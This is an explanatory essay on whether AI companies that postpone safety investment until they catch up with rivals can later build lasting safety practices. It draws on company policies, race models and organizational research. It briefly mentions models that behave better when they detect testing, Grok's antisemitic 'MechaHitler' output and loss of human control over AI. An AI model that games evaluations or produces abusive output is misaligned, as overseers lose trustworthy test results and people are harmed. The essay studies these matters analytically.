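# Does putting off safety investment until a company has caught up ever work?

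## What deferral means and why a company might choose it

Companies that develop advanced AI models divide their money, computing power and staff between making the models more capable and making them safe. Safety work includes testing a model for dangerous abilities, training it to refuse harmful requests, guarding it against theft and studying why models misbehave. A company that enters the field behind its rivals can build up this work alongside its models, or it can put nearly all its resources into catching up and leave most of the safety work for later.

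Deferral means deliberately keeping safety spending low now and planning to raise it after capability parity, the point at which a company's best model performs about as well as the best models of its leading rivals. A late starter is a company that builds its safety staff, tests and rules well after it began to build or sell the risky product. The term covers companies that planned the delay as well as those that did not see the danger, or changed only after an accident or under pressure from a regulator. Late starters exist in any industry with a dangerous product, which helps because older industries have a much longer record than AI companies do.

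The practical question is whether safety practices adopted late become entrenched, meaning that they change decisions, have their own staff and budget, and survive a change of leader or a bad quarter. They may instead be superficial, existing in documents or job titles without changing what the company builds or releases.

### What a company can put off

Safety work comes in several kinds, and they do not all suffer equally from delay. A useful inventory is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), in which METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time.)

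Research is the slowest kind of safety investment. It covers studying how models come to deceive or disobey and inventing methods to prevent this. A company cannot buy results at short notice, though it can read what others publish.

Testing before release is meant to find out how a model could be misused, for example whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Careless testing can miss some of a model's abilities and so understate the danger. Seven of the twelve companies promise to test thoroughly enough to bring out a model's full abilities, and nine say when or how often they will test.

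All twelve companies describe safeguards in the product, such as limits on who can use a model and training that makes it refuse certain requests. A company can add some of these quickly. Eleven companies also promise to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. This kind of security is different because a thief who copies the weights has the model permanently, so better security next year would not undo a theft this year.

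A company can also put off setting rules on who can stop a release. Nine companies set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development. Such rules cost very little money, so a shortage of funds is a poor excuse for not having them. A company that puts them off avoids delay and internal argument.

Most of these policies already postpone some safeguards, but that is not deferral. Anthropic, for instance, must strengthen its protections when tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold the company has set. That trigger depends on what the model can do, whereas deferral depends on where the company stands against its competitors, and a model can become dangerous well before its maker catches up. Thresholds also require a company to test from the start, since it cannot otherwise know when a model has crossed one.

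### When a company has caught up

Whether a company has reached parity depends on the measure. xAI, for example, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX, had already reached parity by its own description in July 2025. It introduced its model Grok 4 that month as "the world's most powerful AI model", in an announcement that Fortune (2025) reproduced.

More than a year later, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reported mixed results on seven tests comparing its new model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Grok 4.7 beat the OpenAI model on five tests and the Anthropic model on three. On a set of legal tasks it scored 19.6%, against 6.7% for Fable 5.1 and 2.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On long tasks at a computer's command line it scored 38.0%, about level with GPT-5.6 Sol but far behind Fable 5.1's 57.9%. Grok 4.7 was also much cheaper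 to use than either. An executive could cite these results as evidence that the company had caught up, or that it had not. If a company promises to spend more on safety once it reaches parity, whoever chooses the tests therefore decides when it has to keep that promise.

### The case for waiting

A defender of deferral would probably begin with marginal danger, the danger that one more model adds to what existing models already pose. If a better model is on the market, a criminal has little reason to use a worse one. On this view, heavy safety spending by a company in fifth place does almost nothing to protect the public, and the same money would do more good once the company's models can do things no others can.

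Similar reasoning appears in mainstream safety policy. According to METR, Meta defines its risk thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Read strictly, that standard favors followers, because a model that only matches what others already offer doesn't uniquely enable anything. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI instead measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's newer model doesn't change the baseline.

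However, if the leader's more capable model refuses dangerous requests, a weaker model without safeguards is more useful to a criminal and adds real danger. The argument therefore works best where an equally capable model is already freely available without effective safeguards. It also hardly applies to harms that do not depend on a model being the best. Two days before the launch of Grok 4, for example, Grok attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, and the existence of stronger chatbots elsewhere did nothing to reduce that harm.

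A second reason to wait is that a company can copy the leaders' safety work. Leading companies publish their safety policies, many of their test methods and much of their research, so a follower can skip the failed experiments and adopt what worked. A company can imitate a policy document in weeks, but it has to hire or train people with the judgment to run a test well or to notice that a result looks wrong.

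Some safety research also seems to need a frontier model, because certain problems may appear only in very capable systems. For example, a model might detect when someone is testing it and behave better during the test. Early work on such problems with a weak model could be wasted. This is a good reason to postpone particular experiments, but a weaker one to postpone hiring the people who would run them, because a team formed after the company catches up will still need time to produce anything.

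Finally, some people argue that a company that fails commercially has no influence. It cannot set an example, shape industry standards or give its safety researchers a powerful model to study. They see early safety spending as a luxury that could make the company lose its place, and with it any chance to do good later. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Musk told employees of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion, that AI will inevitably become impossible for humans to control and that SpaceX must therefore build it before others do. This related argument for getting ahead contains no promise about safety spending afterwards, yet the case for gaining influence first depends entirely on what the company then does with it.

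Lead time is a problem for all of these arguments, even at their strongest. Suppose a company needs eighteen months to assemble a competent testing team. If it begins at parity, it will sell frontier models for eighteen months without that team. To have the team ready at parity, it has to begin eighteen months earlier, while it is still behind and under the most pressure to spend on capability. The marginal danger argument therefore justifies a shorter delay than it first appears to.

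### The case against waiting

Opponents of deferral worry that with each release, the people involved get used to skipping safety steps. A former OpenAI employee made this point in court in 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. The witness did not think the model posed a huge risk, but said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful." A defender of deferral would consider the same release a harmless shortcut. The two sides disagree about whether a company that takes harmless shortcuts for several years can stop when they become harmful. Research on how founding conditions shape firms is directly relevant to that question.

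Hiring is another difficulty, because safety researchers can choose their employer and many would rather not join a company where they expect managers to ignore them. A company without experienced safety staff also has trouble judging the people it interviews. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* cites a former employee who said many people at xAI had grown disillusioned, partly over the lack of safety standards. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sources were anonymous, other complaints concerned Grok's failure to pull ahead of its rivals, and several of those who left were using money from the SpaceX merger to start their own companies.

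The level a company must reach also keeps rising, because rivals keep improving. If a company is a year behind and gains three months on the leaders every year, it needs four years to reach parity. If it only matches their pace, it never catches up, and the deferred safety spending never happens. One person who left xAI in early 2026 described the company as "stuck in the catch-up phase", according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. Assessments later that year conflicted, so a company waiting for a clear moment of parity would have had trouble identifying one. In August, the headline of The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* included the words "Grok Is Falling Behind". In September, the company called Grok 4.7 "highly competitive in its class". By November, IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026) was reporting that Musk had admitted SpaceX could not compete with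 its AI rivals, even as Anthropic and Google paid billions to rent its computing power.

The pressure continues after a company catches up. One weak release can put it behind again, so the reasons it gave for waiting still apply. Constant pressure for output can also reinforce itself, in a cycle that management researchers call a capability trap.

These objections are stronger against some kinds of delay than others. Postponing research that needs a frontier model looks defensible, but postponing security or the rules on stopping a release looks much less so. A security failure can be irreversible, and delaying the rules saves almost no money.

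### Does any company admit to it?

No AI executive or investor appears to have said publicly that a company should keep safety spending low until it catches up and then raise it. xAI's official position is close to the opposite. The company says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it builds safety evaluations into the whole development of a model and hires safety researchers.

The closest official wording to a deferral plan is in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), where the company expects "significant changes as the capabilities of our models expand." That wording is consistent with deferral, but also with carefully adjusting safeguards as the danger grows. Musk came closer to an admission under oath, though he acknowledged a risk rather than a plan to defer. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* records his testimony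 that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and that this applies to xAI.

Observers mostly infer deferral from conduct. When Grok 4 launched, Fortune judged that Musk had put speed ahead of safety in his zeal to catch up. The inference is reasonable but incomplete, because deferral includes an intention to do more later, and low spending has other explanations. Managers may not believe in the danger, or they may dislike safety measures on principle. One former xAI employee told The Verge that Musk regards them as censorship. Until a company catches up, outsiders can't easily tell whether it plans to invest in safety later or never will. Any list of companies that appear to be deferring probably includes some that had no such plan, which would make deferral look worse than it is.

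### Four tests of an entrenched practice

Intentions are hard to observe, so it makes more sense to judge a late practice by what it does. Four tests, based on the definition of an entrenched practice, describe what an outsider could look for.

Good evidence that the practice changes decisions would be a product that the company delayed, altered or cancelled because of a safety finding. A long report that appears after the company has set the launch date is weak evidence.

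It is a bad sign when a company's safety work has no budget or staff of its own, because people who do it only when their main job allows will tend to drop it when a deadline approaches. A separate budget does not guarantee influence, however.

A written power to halt a release is some evidence that someone can overrule a launch, and nine of the companies in METR's comparison have published conditions for halting one. An occasion when someone used that power and the company obeyed is stronger evidence. A model can reach the public without review even when a company has a review board, as GPT-4 did in India through a business partner.

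Many safety efforts depend on one committed person, and that person's departure tests whether the company will continue the work without them. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported one such departure, that of Jimmy Ba, the xAI cofounder who led its research and safety efforts and left in February 2026.

A practice can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a well-funded team may have no say over launches. A recent practice may have had no chance to pass the last test, because a company can pass it only after its leadership changes. It is often too early to judge a program that is a year old.

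### Why "ever works" is hard to judge

The surviving evidence on deferral is a skewed sample. Companies that deferred safety and then went bankrupt leave few records, while successful firms leave archives, official histories and retired executives who tend to remember events favorably. This makes deferral look better than it was. Disasters create the opposite bias because they produce public inquiries and court documents, so the worst failures can be better recorded than ordinary successes. It is difficult to say which bias is larger.

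Luck can also make deferral look safe, because a few years without a disaster are weak evidence when disasters are rare. If weak safety work gives a company a one in twenty chance of disaster each year, about 77 of every 100 such companies will have had none after five years, and their managers may conclude that waiting was harmless.

Researchers also cannot observe what would have happened if a company had spent on safety earlier. A company that starts late and ends up with strong safety practices might have had them sooner, and with less harm to its customers, if it had started early. It might also have run out of money and closed. When the change follows a scandal or a new law, the outside pressure may have caused it, and a company that defers today cannot count on the same pressure arriving in time. Comparing similar firms helps, but companies do not choose their safety budgets at random,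 and those that start early may differ in many other ways.

One well-documented case could show that putting off safety investment can work. A company deciding what to do now needs to know how often late safety work succeeds and under what conditions, which it cannot learn from a single success.

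## Formal models of when to invest

Economists, philosophers and management researchers have modeled several parts of the decision to defer safety investment, including when to pay for protection against an uncertain danger, how rivals trade safety for speed, and how an organization loses skills that nobody maintains. A formal model states its assumptions exactly, so a reader can trace each result to the assumption that produces it. These models can show what would have to be true for a company to gain by waiting, but they cannot establish how often late safety work succeeds.

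### When waiting has value

Economists call the ability to postpone a decision an option. It has value when a company cannot recover what it spends and does not yet know what it will need. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies deciding when to adopt AI, starts from the standard result that a small expected profit is not enough to justify an irreversible investment, because a company that invests now gives up the chance to decide later with better information.

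Suppose a company faces one of two equally likely dangers but does not yet know which. A defense against either one costs 10 and prevents damage worth 30, but does nothing against the other. Buying one defense now has an expected gain of 5, and buying both has a gain of 10. Waiting to identify the danger and then buying the right defense gains 20, but only if the company identifies the danger before the damage occurs. If the chance that the damage comes first is above one half, the expected gain from waiting falls below 10, and the company should buy both defenses immediately.

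*Technical Uncertainty in Real Options with Learning* (2018) models a firm that can delay developing a natural resource while it learns how much of it there is. The option to wait is worth most at the start and loses value as the deadline nears, because the firm has little time left to learn. For an AI company, this result supports delaying safety investment while its models are weak and the danger is distant, but much less as it catches up.

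According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a postponed decision counts as an option only if the company has a credible right to act later, a limit on what it can lose in the meantime, and a real decision to make when the time comes. Deferred safety work meets these conditions poorly, because experienced staff may not be available later, the loss from stolen model weights has no obvious limit, and the company can decide for itself what counts as having caught up. Waiting also builds no skill, so the paper favors small pilot projects that let a firm learn while leaving the larger choice open. The equivalent in safety would be a small testing team that starts work well before the company catches up.

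*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the philosopher Toby Ord, makes a related argument about work on dangers to humanity's survival. The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, so early work may address the wrong danger, use the wrong method or duplicate what others would have done anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

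Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Ord's examples include setting a better course, improving one's own skills or organization, and growth, meaning bringing in people or money for later use. An hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred later hours. Some research also has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning each stage must end before the next can begin, so extra staff cannot shorten it much. Ord was least certain about this effect and noted that examples from business suggest lead times of a couple of years at most.

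Ord's reasoning supports postponing research on one specific failure of future models, but not postponing hiring, training or setting rules on releases, which count as growth or self-improvement. Ord also assumed a long horizon. In surveys at the time, experts gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, which left 25 to 35 years before most of the risk would arrive. A company that defers for two or three years while selling frontier models will gain much less clarity by waiting.

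*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the choice between early and late safety research for an AI lab that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S. The chance of catastrophe at any moment is the danger the lab's models would pose without this knowledge, multiplied by e^(−S), so each increase of 0.69 in S halves it. Pausing for a month to do safety research is worthwhile if m × A is greater than w, where m is the knowledge the lab gains in that month, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger during the pause from the model the lab already has.

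Gan's scenario covers the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if this period runs at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the basic version, a 12-month pause for safety research helps most if it starts immediately, which cuts the risk to 15%. An immediate pause remains best even if better models make safety research three times as productive, an idea that Gan connects with Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If half of what researchers learn early becomes useless as models advance, the best starting date moves by only two months.

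Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when both conditions hold. In this scenario, the best pause then begins after about nine months and leaves a 27% risk of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. The claim that safety research should wait for frontier models therefore depends on both conditions. Gan's inputs are judgments rather than measurements, and many experts put the chance of catastrophe far lower, but the best starting date does not depend on that chance.

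### A race between teams

The lab in Gan's model has no active rivals, whereas a company that defers safety does so because of its rivals. Many later models of that situation build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

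A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, where e is enmity. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one in n when there are n teams. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety.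 A higher μ means more safety, because skill then affects the outcome more than skipping precautions does.

When every team knows every team's capability, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team would have to take too great a risk to overtake the leader. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead accepts a 20% chance of disaster, and one that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% chance.

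In the model, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk of disaster is zero when no team knows any capabilities, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when every team knows all of them. With five teams, the risks are 60%, 67% and 67%.

These results count against deferral. In the version with full information, a lead is what allows a company to take precautions, and at parity the lead is zero, so the winner takes none. A follower that catches up still faces pressure to cut corners, and it also removes the leader's room for caution. On this account, a company would have to get well ahead of its rivals before it could invest in safety.

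The result depends on the assumption that safety subtracts directly from speed. If customers prefer safer products, or if testing catches faults that would have delayed a launch, the conflict is milder. Each team also chooses its safety level only once, so the model covers a company's willingness to give up speed for safety but not its ability to build up the necessary skill later.

### Later race models

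Later work has qualified the finding about information. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that rivals compete less when they discover that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they discover that they are close. The dangerous case is again the one near parity. On balance, though, races in which everyone's capabilities are public are usually less risky than races in which each side knows only its own.

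A company that defers safety investment often expects to be richer once it catches up. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at a critical market size. Above that size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. A company that has more money when it catches up will therefore not necessarily be safer.

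*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a constant speed g, slower than the firms' full speed. Whenever the more capable firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firm that is behind adds nothing to this risk, which is the marginal danger argument in mathematical form.

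Whether the firms race or show restraint depends on how the danger compares with the rewards of development. Suppose a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the effective danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that both start at the safety threshold cannot sustain restraint. If it is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between these cutoffs, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

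In the restrained equilibrium, a firm that is behind races at full speed until it catches up, and the leader may pause to let it. Both firms can then settle into developing only as fast as safety allows, which is roughly what defenders of deferral hope for. However, the safety threshold in the model rises by itself, and neither firm pays for it or needs a safety team, so the model doesn't show whether a latecomer could build a safety team.

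Other recent models share this limitation. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), safety improves over time at a rate that no player controls, which the paper lists as a limitation. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that races has a safety level of 0.85, and one that observes a moratorium has a level of 1, so no country can race first and invest afterward. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of states competing over risky technologies, is more useful on timing. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the technology only if it catches up. That laggard becomes dangerous when it reaches parity, so its safety work would have to be ready by then.

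Experiments on these incentives are rare. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants in a game where they repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5, but each Unsafe choice raised the chance that a win or tie would end in a setback. The planned tests found no evidence that a higher maximum risk or players' own attitudes to risk changed behavior.

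In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so and when they had fallen behind in the race. Those who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it again later, which fits the worry that early shortcuts become habits but could also mean that some people are less cautious than others. The effects of falling behind and of starting with Unsafe were statistically weak in some versions of the analysis.

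### The capability trap

Race models explain why a company might underspend on safety, but not what happens inside the company while it does. Management researchers have studied this mostly in factories, where the neglected work is maintenance and training. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains how the capability trap works, where "capability" means an organization's skill at a task, not the power of an AI model.

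In this account, output depends on how much people work and how skilled the organization is. Skill grows slowly through training, maintenance and fixing recurring faults, and it erodes when neglected. Managers compare output with a target, and a shortfall triggers four feedback loops.

In the Work Harder loop, managers press people to work longer or faster. This quickly raises output and shrinks the shortfall, but only while the extra effort lasts. In the Work Smarter loop, managers invest in skill instead. This raises the output of every later hour, but only after a delay of a few months for a simple machine process, or several years for something as complex as product development.

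The two responses compete for people's limited time, which creates the Reinvestment loop. If staff give up improvement work to meet a target, their skill erodes, the shortfall grows and the pressure rises again. The same loop can also help a company, since better skill leaves more time for further improvement.

The Shortcuts loop makes the trap hard to notice. Skipping maintenance frees time immediately, and the equipment keeps running well for a while, an interval Repenning and Sterman call a "grace period". During it, a supervisor gets more output and lower costs, and the neglect appears to do no harm.

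In one of their two simulations of a hypothetical process, managers put more effort into working harder, and output rises at once but then sinks below its starting level as skill decays. In the other, managers put more effort into improvement, and output falls at first but then rises and stays above its starting level. Anyone who compares the policies by output in the first few months will therefore choose the wrong one.

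The model grew out of more than a dozen in-depth case studies in industries such as semiconductors, oil and cars. The most detailed, *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002), is based on 64 interviews about two improvement programs led by the same executive in one division of an American carmaker. The manufacturing program cut the average time to make a product from about fifteen days to less than one. The product development program mostly failed because engineers had to learn the new process while meeting their old deadlines. Managers blamed the engineers for lacking discipline.

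Managers can learn the wrong lesson from such episodes. Suppose they demand six more hours of productive work per person each week. Workers find two of those hours by cutting breaks and four by quietly dropping training and improvement work. The managers see the extra output but not what was dropped, so they overestimate the benefit of pressure by a factor of three and apply it again. Similarly, executives at an AI company who skip a safety test and launch faster could conclude that the test was unnecessary.

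Some organizations do escape. A team at the chemical company Du Pont built a simulation game that let staff experience the early costs and later gains of better maintenance. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the program by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. Adoption was not random, so some of the difference may reflect better management. Later company-wide job cuts limited the program's growth.

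BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, took up the same approach in 1994. Its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, which managers expected because they had played the game. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents and lost hours fell by a factor of four. The work continued even after BP announced it would close the refinery, which another company then bought.

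Landry and Sterman suggest in *The Capability Trap* (2017) that the downward cycle is more common than the upward one. Time taken from improvement is lost automatically, whereas time freed up by better skill helps only if managers choose to reinvest it. One of their examples is the Washington, DC, subway, where a former general manager recalled that two-thirds of the people due at safety training sessions missed them because their managers wanted them elsewhere. They present their cases as an initial assessment and warn that other vicious cycles can look similar.

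The trap fits AI safety imperfectly. In a factory, neglected maintenance eventually lowers the output that managers watch. That drop drives the cycle, but it also gives managers a chance to notice the problem. Neglected safety testing may never make an AI model less capable or less profitable. The downward spiral might therefore be weaker, but the grace period could last until a serious accident.

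### Two firms, one early and one late

A simple hypothetical example can show when late spending makes up for an early gap. Let S be a firm's safety skill. Each quarter, S loses 10% of its value as people leave and methods go out of date, then gains whatever the firm invests. Firms A and B both begin with S at zero. Firm A invests 20 every quarter, while Firm B invests nothing for eight quarters and then 40 a quarter.

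| Quarters since B began investing | Firm A | Firm B | Firm B if only half its spending takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 123 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 130 | 76 | 38 |
| 3 | 137 | 108 | 54 |
| 4 | 144 | 138 | 69 |
| 5 | 149 | 164 | 82 |
| 12 | 176 | 287 | 144 |

Firm A is at about 114 when B begins, and B overtakes it in the fifth quarter. By then B has spent 200 and A has spent 260, so on these assumptions deferral works and costs less.

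This happens largely because skill fades, so much of what A bought early has lost its value by the time B starts. If skill never faded, B would need eight quarters to catch up, by which point the two firms would have spent the same amount. If it faded by 20% a quarter, B would overtake A in its third quarter. Deferral therefore looks better the faster safety methods, knowledge and experience lose their value.

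B also needs its late spending to be as effective as A's early spending. If only half of B's spending takes effect, the gap shrinks by 10% a quarter but never closes, even though B spends twice as much as A. Late spending can be less effective because late fixes cost more or because changing an established firm disrupts it, and researchers have measured both effects. In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of two countries developing AI, the follower's safety research is also assumed to be half as productive as the standard rate.

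Rushing may also be inefficient. In Gan's scenario, moving all computing power into safety research multiplies safety research's share by 20 but makes learning only about 2.7 times faster. If B's doubled spending followed the same curve, it would add about 24 a quarter instead of 40, and B would not overtake until the thirteenth quarter.

### Parity as a moving target

Firm B waits for exactly eight quarters, but a company that waits for parity depends on the leader's pace and may never start spending.

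Copying the leader does not necessarily solve this problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a follower that does its own research and also closes a share of its gap with the leader by copying. If the leader improves at a steady pace, the gap can settle at a constant size. Suppose the leader's models improve by 10 points a quarter, while the follower's improve by 5 points through its own research, plus 20% of the remaining gap through copying. The gap settles at 25 points, because copying then adds the other 5 points the follower needs to match the leader's pace. The follower keeps improving but never catches up. If the leader speeds up to 12 points a quarter, the gap widens to 35 points.

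If the leader stopped completely, this follower would catch up in the fourth quarter. Gan uses a similar estimate from the AI Futures Project, that if the leading country stopped advancing, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader pauses only if its AI is not too far above the safety threshold. When safety is far behind, which is when safety research is most needed, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it races forever and a follower with the same top speed never catches up.

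*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) helps explain why a company still has an incentive to race after it has caught up. It divides this incentive into three parts, none of which disappears when the company catches up: a preference for profits now over profits later, the fact that others bear much of the danger, and the contest itself.

### Harm during the delay

Many of these models leave out the harm a company does while it waits. Armstrong and colleagues count only a disaster caused by the winning team, and Fudenberg and Koh count only danger from the most capable firm. The capability trap is about lost output. These simplifications keep the mathematics manageable, but they can make a long delay look harmless.

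If firm B waits 16 quarters instead of eight, it overtakes firm A in the sixth quarter after it starts investing rather than the fifth. The difference is small because A's skill levels off as it approaches 200. But B's total shortfall in skill, added up over every quarter until it overtakes A, rises from about 750 to about 2,070. If harm grows with missing skill, the longer delay does nearly three times as much damage.

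Gan counts the danger during a delay and finds that it depends heavily on when the delay happens. At the start of the 18-month scenario, operating the existing AI model carries a risk of about 0.2% a month. If development continues at full speed, three-quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. By about month 16, a pause with the usual share of safety research does more harm than good, because the model already in use is so dangerous and little future danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. A company that waits until it has caught up to begin safety work may be starting late in this scenario, when its models are the most dangerous it has ever run.

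The only catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The model leaves out fraud, harmful advice and abusive output, which can begin with a company's first product. For those harms, the length of the delay matters more than whether the company eventually catches up.

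## Studies of whether young firms can change how they were founded

The hypothetical Firm B could start building safety skill as soon as it chose to spend the money. A real company that has put speed first for several years also has to change the people and habits it picked up in that time. Sociologists have studied how hard such change is by following young firms and recording what happened when they abandoned their founders' way of running things. The main studies concern how firms manage employees, so they apply to safety only by analogy.

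### Why early choices last

In 1965, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that organizations keep features of the period in which they were founded long after it ends. Researchers call this imprinting. In a 2013 review of the research, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik write that an organization takes on features of its surroundings during a short period when it is unusually open to influence, and keeps them after the surroundings change. They also think such periods can recur later in a firm's life, so a company that missed its first chance to build in safety may get another.

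Hiring is probably the simplest way for an imprint to last. Founders recruit people who like their way of working, and those people later choose their own colleagues. Rewards have a similar effect, since staff learn which achievements lead to promotion and people who value other things tend to leave. Early routines last because later ones have to fit around them, so a company that settles its launch schedule before it has any safety tests will have to fit the tests into that schedule.

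These habits also support each other. Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996), in *The Road Taken*, point out that firms investing heavily in training gain more from screening applicants carefully and keeping the people they hire, so changing one practice can reduce the value of the others. In their sample of 100 young technology firms, the founder's ideas about employment predicted which personnel policies the firm later adopted, when it adopted them, and how quickly it hired its first full-time personnel manager.

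Michael Hannan and John Freeman's 1984 theory of structural inertia explains why firms resist change even when it might help them. Investors, customers and employees prefer organizations that perform reliably. Reliability comes from stable routines and clear lines of authority, which are then hard to alter. Hannan and Freeman thought an organization's mission was hardest to change, followed by its form of authority, its core technology and skills, and its marketing. A university, for example, replaces textbooks constantly but would struggle to turn a liberal arts curriculum into vocational training. At an AI company, adding a safety test is more like replacing a textbook. Giving safety staff the power to stop a release changes who has authority, so it would probably meet much more resistance.

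Hannan, Polos and Carroll (2002) developed part of this theory into formal theorems in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I*. In their model, the more a change matters to a firm's structure and culture, the more it raises the firm's risk of failure, and the risk grows the longer the reorganization lasts. This favors a quick change over years of partial ones, but the result is derived from assumptions, not data.

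### The Stanford project

The most detailed data come from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which James Baron and Michael Hannan started in 1994. It covered young Silicon Valley firms in fields such as computing, telecommunications, semiconductors and medical technology. Each firm had at least 10 employees when it entered the study, and the typical firm was six years old.

Interviewers asked a founder of each firm whether they had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" at the start, and asked the current chief executive a similar question about the present. The researchers coded the answers on three dimensions: attachment (what keeps employees at the firm), selection (the basis for hiring them) and control (how the firm coordinates and checks their work). The categories on these dimensions combine in 36 ways, but Burton (2001) found in *The Company They Keep* that 57% of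 154 founders fitted one of five models.

| Employment model | Attachment | Selection | Control | Share of founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Specific skills | Peers and culture | 32.5% |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 8.4% |
| Commitment | Belonging to the company | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 7.1% |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Specific skills | Formal procedures | 5.2% |
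| Autocracy | Money | Specific skills | Direct oversight | 3.9% |

The star model resembles academic science. AI companies that compete for a small number of famous researchers probably come close to it.

Founders may misremember their original plans or adjust their accounts to match what the firm became. One result suggests that this was not a serious problem. The founder's original model predicted how many managers and administrators a firm had by the time of the interviews, while the current chief executive's model did not. If people had been adjusting their accounts to match the present firm, the chief executive's answers should have matched it better than the founder's did.

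### Who leaves when the model changes

In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) compared these models with yearly staff turnover at 101 of the firms between 1991 and 1995. Turnover averaged 13%. It was higher at firms where the current chief executive's model differed from the founder's, and it rose with the number of dimensions on which the two models differed.

The analysis predicts the square root of turnover. In the simplest version, the predictions convert to turnover of about 7% a year when no dimension has changed, 11% when one has, 15% when two have and 21% when all three have. The researchers report a gap of only 3.92 points between the extremes because they squared the effect instead of converting both predictions and taking the difference. The effect was almost as large after they controlled for each firm's size, age, industry, funding and changes of chief executive.

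Changing the employment model affected staff turnover more than changing the chief executive did. Firms lost more staff in years when their chief executive changed, but more than half of that effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for changes in the employment model, and the rest was not statistically significant.

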